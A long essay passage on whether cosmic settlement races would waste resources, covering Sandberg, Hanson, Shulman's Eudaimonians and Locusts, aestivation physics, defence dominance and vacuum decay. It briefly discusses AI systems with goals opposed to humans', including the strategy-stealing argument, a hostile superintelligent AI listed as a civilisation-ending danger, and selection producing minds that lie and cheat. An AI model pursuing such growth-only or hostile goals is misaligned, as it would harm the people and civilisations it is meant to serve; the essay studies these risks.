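Extra stars make the long jump faster, so a racer might keep gathering them until its probes reached the speed limit. One solar system has enough resources to launch probes to the whole reachable universe at a Lorentz factor of 2. For probes of a fixed mass, the matter needed grows in proportion to the Lorentz factor, so even an extreme factor of 10<sup>8</sup> takes at most about 10<sup>8</sup> solar systems. Out of some 10<sup>22</sup> stars, that is one in 10<sup>14</sup>. Sandberg expresses this as a distance, with the racer harvesting a sphere only 464 times as wide as the one it needs for a factor of 2.

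Probes that carry fuel for braking get heavier as they get faster. With perfect rockets, the resources needed grow with the square of the Lorentz factor, to at most about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> solar systems, still fewer than one star in three million. With fusion brakes and 30-gram payloads, a fleet at a Lorentz factor of 100 would use about 300 billion suns, also a trivial share. At a factor of 1,000, the same fleet would use about 8% of all the stars, but the gas they fly through would melt the probes long before they reached that speed.

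Sandberg concluded that fast settlement on a large scale need not waste significant resources, with two exceptions, either of which could use up any amount of matter. The first is a route so dangerous that a group has to send enormous numbers of spare probes. The second is a race in which the rivals have reached the speed limit and can improve their chances only by launching more probes.

The lottery brings back the contest model. With two equal rivals, that means burning half the prize, if they own enough to burn.

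### A few long jumps or many short ones

Someone in an online discussion of the question suggested a simple case in which two powers each own half of one galaxy and can burn what they own to compete for a second galaxy. Each does best by burning half of its holdings, so together they destroy half a galaxy and finish with one and a half between them.

If the prize is worth at least twice what the two powers own together, they burn everything they have competing for it. If every jump multiplies their joint holdings by r, where r is 2 or more, and they consider only the current jump, they lose 1/r of all resources over many jumps. They lose half if each jump doubles their holdings, a tenth if it multiplies them by ten, and one part in a billion if it multiplies them by a billion. If the prize is worth less than twice their joint holdings, they lose an amount equal to half the prize.

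I think this is the main difference between Sandberg and Hanson. Settlers who launch directly at distant galaxies make about two jumps, and each multiplies their holdings billions of times, so the waste is negligible even if they burn everything they own both times. Hanson's settlers have one surviving successor per colony at the front, so they never gain enough from one jump to make what they burned on the previous one negligible.

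The range of a single flight matters most in deciding between them, and it depends largely on those rare, large dust grains. Hanson's later chapter on the frontier assumes that seeds cannot reliably cross a million light years. If they can, settlers could skip almost all of the stops. Even settlers with slow probes would need few stops. Sandberg reports that a coasting probe launched at half of light speed would extend its reach by 86% if it stopped once every billion years to speed up again, compared with 90% if it stopped continually.

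*The Search for Technosignatures*, a 2026 review, notes that the speed of an expanding civilisation depends on how long it takes to harvest energy at each stop, as well as on its spacecraft. Slow harvesting favours long jumps and limits how much a colony in a hurry can use up. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. The rest remains for anyone who can later turn it into energy, unless the colony can convert matter directly into energy itself, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes.

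Both views still have supporters. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that settlement with much slower probes would take little energy. A civilisation could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years, using a "vanishing" share of its energy budget. By contrast, *3 stages of competition for the long term future* warns that a contest for the galaxy would bring conflict and "squandered resources", but does not calculate how much. In the online discussion, one participant used to think Hanson was probably right, but put the chance at about 30% after looking into the question. They thought speed alone was unlikely to use up most of the value, but that rivals might still do so by sending more and more craft to fight over each new system.

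### Saving resources for a colder universe

Sandberg still thought that settlement could do harm. Distant settlements cannot enforce rules on one another, and if they set out with bad rules or none, they might use their resources too early. That could lose a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than any loss from rocket fuel.

The figure comes from the physics of computing. A computer can in principle do most of its work while losing almost no energy, but it has to erase some information to correct errors. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives this minimum as 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules for heat radiated into today's sky, which is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

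The sky cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, set by faint radiation from the accelerating expansion. A joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that, by this arithmetic, the mass of the Earth could one day power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. They suggested that aliens might be "aestivating", or sleeping through the hot season, which would explain why nobody has seen them.

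In practice the gain from waiting might be much smaller. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, which the sky will reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. A power that waited until then would get about 270 million times as much computation per joule as it would now.

A settler who burns one part in 10<sup>14</sup> of its matter to launch probes loses the same share of its future computation whether or not it waits. The large factor applies to resources that rivals consume early for fear of losing them. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a waiting civilisation can hold its territory and has solved its coordination problems, and they treat such civilisations as singletons in Bostrom's sense.

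*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) raises a serious objection to the thermodynamics. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else, and the original argument depends on the assumption that the disorder must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of hot things near cold things. An engine running between the two can power the erasure and leave the disorder in the colder one, until both reach the same temperature. Each bit of order used up this way erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. Gurses also allows that a new place to put disorder, or one colder than the sky, would get around the usual minimum.

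On this account, waiting for a colder sky helps only those who already control all the matter they can reach and have used up the order in it. By the formula in the reply, the owner of a leftover body at 300 degrees above absolute zero could use it to erase about a thousand times as many bits by waiting for the sky to cool from 3 degrees to 0.003. Bennett and colleagues add that their model leaves out much of the real physics of an expanding universe, so even this gain is uncertain.

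Their reply removes the penalty for using resources early, provided the user is careful. Energy that escapes into the open sky still can't be used later, and launch beams and rocket exhaust would send a great deal of it there. The reply also gives powers a new reason to expand, because even inert matter could be used to build containers that trap background radiation, which could then absorb more disorder.

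Rivals might also waste energy by computing at high temperatures. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, finds that computers near the theoretical limit can do thirty times as many operations per joule at 10 kelvin as at 300 kelvin. But a colder computer needs more surface to shed its heat, about 425 square metres per watt at 12 kelvin, compared with a thousandth of a square metre at 300 kelvin. A power should therefore run its computers cold if it is short of energy and hot if it is short of hardware. Rivals trying to build up their strength quickly would probably be short of hardware first.

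## Would competition favour settlers who care only about growth?

In the contest model, each rival would give up the race for an even split if it could trust the other to do the same. Settlers who want to race for its own sake might refuse, because they don't regard the resources they burn as a loss. It therefore matters a great deal whether such settlers tend to win.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats these as two separate dangers in ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*. He is fairly hopeful about the milder one, which includes Hanson's race for the stars, because every party would prefer to stop the waste, and an advanced civilisation should be better than ours at bargaining and making binding promises. In the harder case, a party's values give it a competitive advantage. An agreement is then little help, because the party that is ahead has no reason to sign it.

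### Can good settlers copy ruthless ones?

One reply is that good settlers can do whatever ruthless ones do and still keep their values. A utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible, might compete with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both would start by collecting matter, energy and ships, and both would need to protect them. The utilitarian can copy everything the maximiser does until it is time to use those resources to build happy minds instead of paperclips.

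Writers on AI call this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, because the first player could adopt any such strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), considers a world that humans share with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable one that gains it about as much flexible influence, meaning influence useful for many different ends. If humans held 99% of all resources and the AI 1%, the humans could split into 99 coalitions, each as large as the AI and each copying its strategy. On average they would still hold 99% at the end, since copying preserves a group's share but doesn't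 increase it.

Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson's model two decades earlier, replied that this is more a goal to work towards than a fact to rely on. It is a good goal only if a share of flexible influence would get people most of what they want, and if the copying is not too hard to achieve. Dai saw reasons to doubt both. People make mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano agreed that some people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time. If either condition fails, Dai thought, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to stop hostile AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to stop them together. Either could amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

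### What gives a locust its edge

Carlsmith's main example of a rival that nobody can safely copy is the locust, a settler that wants only to grow and take resources as fast as possible, and has no further use for them. On reaching a galaxy, it might burn all of it to fly 1% faster to the next. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser could copy this only by destroying the resources they came for. Those two could agree to stop burning galaxies for speed, but the locust would gain nothing by joining them.

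The contest model gives a rough estimate of how much a locust, which doesn't count its spending as a cost, would hurt an ordinary rival. Two ordinary rivals for a prize worth 100 each come out 25 ahead. If one is instead a locust that spends 64, the other does best to spend 16, for an expected share of 20 and a gain of 4. If the locust has 100 to spend, the other does best to spend nothing and let it take the whole prize.

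The speed of light limits how often a locust can use this advantage, because a probe can become 1% faster only if it flies below about 99% of light speed. By Sandberg's figures, settlers could reach that speed with a trivial share of the resources at stake. A locust's advantage is therefore largest if something keeps all probes slow, or if most of them fail on the way.

Carlsmith gives other reasons to think that some rivals would be hard to copy. A rival might lie, cheat and steal where good settlers would refuse. The most efficient society might depend on tyranny or exploited workers. The success of liberal democracies over a century or two is weak evidence against this. Good settlers might have frail human bodies to protect. They might also use resources to make sure that their descendants share their values, which a rival needn't do if it doesn't mind what its descendants want. Some values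 may also be easier than others to spread by persuasion.

Caution can put settlers at a disadvantage too. Those who stop to reflect on what is worth doing, or to check whether their plans cause suffering, leave later than those who don't. The hasty ones may be making a mistake even by their own standards, but they still arrive first. A race to launch could also leave too little time to agree on safeguards and fit them to every probe.

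Carlsmith admits that the comparison is slightly unfair, since it lets a critic search through all possible values for a set that beats yours. A real rival might have scruples or weaknesses, and perhaps nobody will build a pure locust. Even so, competition may steadily push settlers towards caring only about growth. Whatever their aims, settlers need to grow, and those who come to enjoy growth for its own sake will probably grow a little faster than the rest.

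### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* credits the main counter-argument to Carl Shulman, who published it in 2012. Shulman imagined two advanced civilisations that start near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and the lives they create contain much less happiness, or more misery than happiness. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could fly at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then devote resources to happiness.

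To do this, their probes need to carry instructions for later. Any probe that can build an industry from local materials already needs an AI, detailed star charts and a huge technical library, which Shulman thought might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). An order to turn to welfare at the end might increase the amount of data by a billionth. Data storage is itself a small part of the probe, which also carries engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment, so Shulman guessed that the order would slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth.

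By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days' travel. Shulman expected chance differences, such as the spacing of the stars and collisions with debris, to matter far more. Even a course that swung 7,000 light years to one side at its midpoint, less than a tenth of the width of the Milky Way, would add a hundredth of a light year to the journey.

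Shulman agreed that if settlers could expand for ever, a civilisation with any handicap would lose, since the faster one would eventually surround it and take nearly everything beyond. But the expansion of space limits how far settlers can reach. If the Eudaimonians start ten light years ahead and are slower by a trillionth, the Locusts need ten trillion light years to catch up, about 600 times the distance to the farthest reachable galaxy. With a handicap of 1%, the Locusts would catch up after only a thousand light years, so the argument depends on the handicap being tiny.

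The instructions could simply tell the probes to obey later messages, which would also help settlers who want time to reflect. They could launch at once and reflect while the probes travelled. On a journey of a billion light years at a Lorentz factor of 10, a radio message sent up to five million years after the launch would still arrive before the probes. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the settlers would have about 12,600 years to decide. If the race pushed the Lorentz factor to 100, they would have only 125 years. The scheme also requires probes that no rival can fool with a forged message.

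Shulman also thought the Eudaimonians could avoid most of the burning. Locusts that had fallen behind the frontier would keep wasting resources on ever smaller gains. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of reaching the front, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to send advice to the leaders. The Eudaimonians would do such things only while the extra territory was worth more than what they burned. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, and they would not burn the last galaxies at all. Restraint late in the journey matters because settlers reach about half of all the galaxies in its last fifth.

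But a draw with the Locusts could be a heavy loss. Shulman noted that if the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the outcome might be only half as good as a universe in which the Eudaimonians had no rivals.

### Does patience survive the race?

Hanson accepted that settlers who began with a large part of the frontier could end up with a large part of whatever was left unburned. But they would have to compete as hard as everyone else, and start using an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race much. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

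The program then has to be copied intact, and Shulman expected computers to do this far better than living things. Suppose that every bit in an exabyte of instructions has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption. A single copy will contain about eight trillion errors. If the probe carries three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, about 24 million errors remain. If the copies fail independently, seven of them reduce the chance of even one error to less than one in 3,000, and each further pair cuts that risk by a factor of more than 200,000.

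This protects the wording of the instructions, but a probe clever enough to solve new problems may also come to interpret the same words differently. One of Shulman's commenters worried about probes like this within the wave of settlement, mutants whose goals had changed in a way that helped them spread.

How much a mutant gains depends on the size of the handicap and how often selection can act on it. In the table, patient settlers and locusts each start with half the frontier, and the patient settlers have slightly fewer surviving colonies in every generation. The entries show the patient settlers' final share.

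| Generations | Handicap of 1% | Handicap of one in a million | Handicap of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (direct flights to distant galaxies) | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 million (hops of 100 light years) | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |

If settlers fly directly to distant galaxies, even a 1% handicap hardly matters, because settlement is over before selection has had time to work. If they move in short hops, as in Hanson's model, a handicap of one part in a million is enough to wipe them out. Settlers with the handicap Shulman supposed, one part in a trillion, would survive in either case. So patient settlers lose only if there are many generations and their values handicap them much more than Shulman supposed. Some items on Carlsmith's list, such as refusing to exploit workers, could easily be a handicap of more than a trillionth.

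The handicap also grows when the race ends, because patient settlers then spend resources on happy lives while locusts don't. Until then, the two behave almost identically, so it hardly matters if some patient lineages turn into locusts on the way. The same commenter pointed out that, after the race, settlers might have to put everything they had into weapons, unless they could hold their territory with only part of their resources.

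Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large. The need for defence might spoil some long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years to compute in a colder universe, but the owners could at least use up their resources quickly, before anybody took them. If Bennett and colleagues are right about the physics of computing, a careful owner would lose little by doing so.

The commenter also asked who would fund probes that create happiness for strangers billions of years later, when plain replicators are easier to build and benefit the sender just as much. Shulman thought it would be hard to inspire people to mobilise huge resources for replicators. A probe with a purpose could offer its backers scientific information, a buffer against aliens, or even material sent slowly back from elsewhere in the galaxy. The commenter accepted the first two benefits more readily than the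 third.

A commenter also worried that the probes themselves might suffer. If running out of energy felt like starving to death, the suffering of the many that failed could outweigh the happiness created at the end. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing, so minds built for their own sake would far outnumber those on probes. The commenter then conceded that they had probably been too pessimistic.

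### A future that nobody chose

Even with no locusts at the start, competition might push settlers towards a future that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The term doesn't cover compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, or competition that people set up on purpose, as in markets and elections. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and the people living in it will probably find it reasonable, because competition will have shaped their preferences too.

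Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. But early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if someone could have asked the whole world.

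Assadi sees two ways this could happen again and last. If technology stops improving, whatever works best at that point may remain the best for ever, and everyone may have to adopt it. Competition could also change what people value. Even if they later gained full control of their future, they would use it to pursue the values they had acquired through competition.

Assadi lists Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) among the few earlier works that discuss such futures at length. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might evolve very fast because people could copy and edit them easily. If conscious experience didn't help them at work, they might lose it, as whales lost their legs.

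Assadi's example from space is Hanson's race, in which settlers who want resources for anything except making more settlers might gradually lose out.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi argues that modern life may be a poor guide to how strong these pressures can be. Economies now grow faster than populations, so most people live well above subsistence and can keep customs that bring no competitive advantage. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". Assadi expects growth to slow as technology approaches the limits set by physics, while the number of minds could keep rising, especially if they are digital. Assadi is less sure that biological populations would keep growing, and recommends a paper that disputes it.

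Assadi names three conditions under which humanity might still choose its future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but lead to a future nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as the people of the Andaman Islands once kept their way of life because no farmers could reach them.

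If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who put them at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, reduced a little to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. To get below 1%, one would need to be about 80% sure of each condition in turn, or almost certain of one of them. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. The formula is there to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility.

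The formula may leave out another way to avoid an evolutionary future. Assadi cites Shulman's argument under defence, and the argument does require settlers who can keep what they have claimed. But it also depends largely on the limited size of the reachable universe, which may end the race after so few generations that competition has little time to change anyone's values. Settlers who launched their probes directly from home might then avoid an evolutionary future even if they had rivals throughout.

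That would require the settlers to leave with values they were happy to keep. Competition on Earth could already have changed those values before the launch, and competition inside each galaxy could go on changing them after the settlers arrived.

### How bad would a world of pure competitors be?

People who trust competition often point out that it produced us. Carlsmith answers with a story in which small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which in turn give rise to big fish that eat the middle-sized ones. A middle-sized fish may be glad that the process produced its kind and still have good reason to stop it before big fish appear.

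Even so, Carlsmith doubts that a world of locusts would be mindless. Real locusts and cancers are short-sighted and have no technology, but settlers who could win a contest for the universe would need excellent technology and a deep understanding of nature. An audience member at one of Carlsmith's talks suggested that a single clever mind might release a stupid, fast-spreading blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith thought this possible, but expected a blight to do badly against intelligent rivals who kept inventing new ways to fight it.

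It is unclear whether such minds would be conscious. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a locust universe would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith is less confident that it would contain pleasure, and expects cooperation to be worthwhile mainly between parties who are useful to each other, which leaves out the weak. A world of many competing kinds of settler might at least be varied and always changing, unlike a uniform universe of paperclips. Carlsmith compares such a world to wild nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling.

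Great intelligence wouldn't necessarily make the winners good either. Carlsmith told ForeCast that this holds even if there are moral truths that any superintelligence would discover. If being wrong about one branch of mathematics somehow made a mind more powerful, strong enough selection would produce brilliant minds that were wrong about that branch. Selection could similarly produce minds that know what is good but don't care about it.

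Carlsmith concludes that unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures probably require firm limits on it, at least where locust values are concerned. He also worries about these limits, because a civilisation that suppresses its competitors may also stop learning. He now regrets the word "locust" because it suggests a pest to exterminate, when most real parties would only tend towards such values and might still accept a bargain.

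The answer affects how much value a single power could add. Suppose a galaxy held by locusts is worth q times as much as one held by good settlers. Leaving waste aside, an even split is worth (1 + q)/2 of what good settlers would make of the whole universe. That is 50% if locust territory is worthless, 75% if it is half as good as the good settlers' territory, and zero if it is as bad as theirs is good. A single power with an even chance of having locust values has the same average value, whatever q is. So if nothing is wasted, a singleton is better than a split with locusts only if its chance of having good values is greater than the share of the universe that good settlers would have won as rivals.

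## Could settlers defend what they hold?

If good settlers and locusts each claim half the universe, the settlers keep their half only as long as they can defend it. Once no unclaimed galaxies are left within reach, each owner can use its territory for whatever it values or for fighting its neighbours. How much goes to fighting depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources.

Suppose an attacker must spend k times as much to take a galaxy as its owner spends defending it. Nobody who wants a galaxy for its resources will spend more than it contains, so the owner is safe from such attackers after spending 1/k of the galaxy on defence. That is half the galaxy if k is 2, but only 1% if k is 100. The second case is an example of defence dominance, in which protecting a resource takes much less than seizing it. Even then, a small owner may not be safe from a very large one. Locusts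 don't count what they burn as a loss, so if k is 100, locusts with more than a hundred galaxies to burn could still defeat an owner who put a whole galaxy into defence.

### The cost of reaching another star

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space warfare. Shulman began by saying that attackers have to bring everything across light years at a large fraction of light speed, while the defenders' equipment is already there. Travelling that fast takes an enormous amount of energy, and a grain of dust can destroy the craft on the way. Attackers could save fuel by flying more slowly, but that would give the defenders more time to prepare.

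Firing from home avoids the journey but makes aiming hard. Lukas Finnveden made this point in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), a post by Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London. To destroy something very distant, an attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, and the target can dodge by moving at random. An attacker one light year away sees where the target was a year ago, and a laser beam takes another year to arrive. Accelerating steadily at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity would move the target two million kilometres in those two years.

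A successful attack may also win very little. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that desperate defenders could destroy everything in their system except the star. An attacker who wanted the star itself would do better to take an undefended one, and billions of those would remain even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy. Once every star within reach has an owner, though, attackers have no easier target.

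Shulman pointed out that a star could be worth capturing even if the attack took a huge amount of energy. A star releases its energy over billions of years, and nobody knows a good way to speed this up. If each attack uses a thousand years of a star's output and a successful attacker holds the new star for a billion years, an attacker that succeeds only once in 100,000 attacks still gets back, on average, ten times the energy it used. But if the owner can burn the star quickly, perhaps by feeding it to a black hole and collecting the energy, there may be little left for an attacker to capture. The owner can use that energy for weapons or its own projects, so a threat to burn the star is more believable than a threat to blow it up for nothing. Shulman declined to say which side would win once all future technology was taken into account.

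### Weapons that only have to destroy

Unlike an invader, a missile doesn't have to slow down on arrival. Launching a one-kilogram missile at 87% of light speed therefore takes only two kilograms of matter, compared with 7.5 for a payload that has to stop, and the missile hits with the energy of about 21 million tonnes of TNT. Lasers might take even fewer resources. Stone quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who imagined a probe that copies itself and builds giant lasers to fire at any planet with signs of technology. The Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to tear the Earth apart against its own gravity, if someone could focus all of it on the planet.

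Dodging works best for small, light things, but the most efficient structures may be large and heavy. By Garrett's figures, a one-gigawatt computer running at 12 degrees above absolute zero would need a cooling surface larger than Germany. Owners who feared attack might have to run smaller, hotter computers and so get much less computing from their energy, even if no attack ever came.

Stone thinks that attackers will eventually beat defenders. Today's countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone also can't imagine a defence against a self-copying probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them. Stone admits that this is a minority view, and that star systems may be easy to defend until their owners can use the whole output of a star. Stone assumes that the probe can keep improving faster than the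 defenders, even though they have a whole system's industry behind them. The argument is more convincing for a surprise attack than for a long war between equals.

### What an 80% chance of defence dominance is worth

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about locusts put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%, and inferred that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter still wanted safeguards while it remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

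The 20% covers only what locusts might take or burn by force. If defence is easy, the locusts also keep whatever they reached first. Suppose, as the commenter's calculation implies, that everything is lost if defence is hard, and that territory held by locusts is worthless. If the locusts reach a tenth of the galaxies first, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%. If they reach half first, the expected loss is 60%.

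The comment had given a number without reasons, so other readers asked for them. The commenter gave much the same argument from distance as Shulman, and conceded that the best structures might be easy to attack. Another reader doubted that distance would help against "acausal" conflict, in which parties who can never meet try to influence each other by predicting each other's actions. The commenter replied that the estimate did not cover this. Another objection was that nobody can defend a galaxy against a weapon that destroys space itself. The commenter agreed, but saw this as a separate danger because such a weapon would not win anyone resources.

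### Can anyone keep the peace?

Even settlers with good defences might fight because they feared each other. The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney warned in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling even the Solar System could be disastrous. Ian Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022) lists Deudney's concerns, including wars between colonies, asteroids steered at enemy planets, and descendants who have little in common with humanity. Deudney also feared for freedom on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies has little need for a large army, but independent colonies would give it a reason to build one, and it might become a tyranny.

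Phil Torres extended the argument to interstellar settlement in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. He argued that settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their own bodies and minds, until they could hardly understand one another. Each group would then arm itself in case the others were hostile, and the others would take its weapons as a sign of hostility. Scholars call this the security dilemma, which can lead to war even if everyone has peaceful intentions.

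People on Earth escape the dilemma partly by having a government that can punish violence. Torres argued that this can't work between the stars because help would arrive too late. If a colony 20 light years away asked Earth for help, and Earth sent a ship at a quarter of light speed, the ship would arrive a century after the call. Threats of retaliation would also be weak, because there would be so many possible attackers that a victim might not know which one to strike. Some groups might attack first to be safe.

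Ćirković replied that aggression and attachment to territory come from biological evolution, so minds that are no longer biological should mostly be free of them. This doesn't answer the security dilemma, which can arise from distrust and dangerous weapons alone. A better answer is that an attack would take a lot of resources, which makes a neighbour's weapons less frightening. Ćirković also ridiculed the idea of a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, as much as turning more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. But Stross's probe could ruin a galaxy for its inhabitants without moving any stars, because it would draw its power from each star it reached.

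Ćirković's main objection was political. He argued that people will become more diverse whether or not they leave Earth, so if diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth too, a conclusion he found repugnant.

Crawford, a planetary scientist, shared Deudney's fear of anarchy in space but thought a federation could prevent it. Each colony would join at its founding and run its own affairs, while the federation guaranteed its citizens' rights. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 in this way, with one civil war. Crawford measured the size of a country by how long a message takes to cross it. A letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, while a radio signal from Earth takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. A signal to the nearest star would take more than four years, so Crawford's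 answer to Deudney doesn't cover the interstellar distances in Torres's argument.

### Vacuum decay

Neither strong defences nor a peace treaty among most of the powers would protect anyone from vacuum decay. In modern physics, fields fill all of space, and a vacuum is a state in which they have less energy than in any similar state. Ours may be a "false" vacuum, like a hollow partway down a hillside, from which the fields could fall into a state with even less energy.

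*Destroying the universe*, a post on the physics of triggering such a fall, compares it to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface takes energy, while converting its interior to the lower state releases energy. If σ is the energy needed per unit of surface and ε the energy released per unit of volume, a bubble of radius r has the energy

E = 4πr<sup>2</sup>σ − (4/3)πr<sup>3</sup>ε

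A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε shrinks and vanishes. A larger one keeps growing, and its wall soon moves at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Other disasters leave gas and dust that could form new stars and perhaps new life, as Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out, but matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble.

The chance of this happening by itself is tiny even over billions of years, but the worry is that somebody could cause it. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that this would take about a thousand Higgs bosons, the particles of the field that gives other particles their mass, overlapping in a tiny region. The energy needed is less than a kilojoule, not enough to warm a cup of tea by one degree. But violent collisions almost never produce this arrangement, and Strumia concluded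 that even the most energetic natural cosmic-ray collisions are safe. The bosons would have to arrive as a single spherical wave closing in on one point, which nobody knows how to make.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at around 25%. It gives a 70% chance that the Higgs field can decay. If it can, there is a 10% chance that somebody could build the right wave to trigger the decay and a 6% chance that tiny artificial black holes would trigger it, which makes about 11% overall. Unknown physics at still higher energies provides a separate 16% chance, based on an 80% chance that our vacuum is unstable in some other way and a 20% chance that anyone could exploit this. According to the paper, success is very unlikely with the resources of only one solar system.

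The commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed about 40%, based on conversations with well-informed people. Physicists disagree sharply. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false. Asked whether any technology could reliably trigger decay if it is false, 11 of the 20 said there was no chance, several of them because nature would already have done it. Five gave 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do whatever physics allows. The paper reports an average of 18.8% for this question, which must be an error, because those five answers alone would bring the average to at least 22.5%.

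Finnveden objected to the reasoning of the five, arguing that a lower vacuum could exist without anyone being able to reach it. Similarly, physicists can describe a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of matter.

Someone would also need a motive to start vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay*, an online account of the survey, suggests that a power might build a trigger to threaten others and gain supremacy, or set it off to end suffering on an astronomical scale. A reader of Carlsmith's talk imagined that a power that wanted to use its resources quickly could start decay at the centre of its territory. The remaining shell would be of little value to more patient rivals because it would soon be gone.

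Settlers at the frontier might outrun the bubbles. In the *Destroying the universe* model, a bubble that starts later can't reach as far, because space is expanding. If a newly settled galaxy took a million years to trigger decay, the outermost settlers would stay ahead by moving at more than about 99.993% of light speed. This is a Lorentz factor of 84, close to the highest that Sandberg thought a probe of ordinary matter could survive. Even at that speed, settlers would save only galaxies near the edge. If they moved more slowly and many galaxies triggered decay, almost nothing they had settled would survive.

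### Why small risks add up

Vacuum decay is one of ten dangers that Stone thinks might end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. The table gives Stone's guesses for six of them.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
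| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |

The other four are the decay of ordinary particles, time travel, contact with other universes, and social collapse or loss of values. Finnveden pointed out that the entries for AI and aliens depend on attack being stronger than defence, which he doubted. He thought an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile machines. Listing vacuum decay separately and also using it as a reason to expect AI or aliens to win would count it twice. Stone's 50% for vacuum decay also rests on the view that anything physics permits is achievable.

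Even so, one real danger of this kind might be enough. If each of N settlements has an independent chance p of setting off a disaster that destroys all of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

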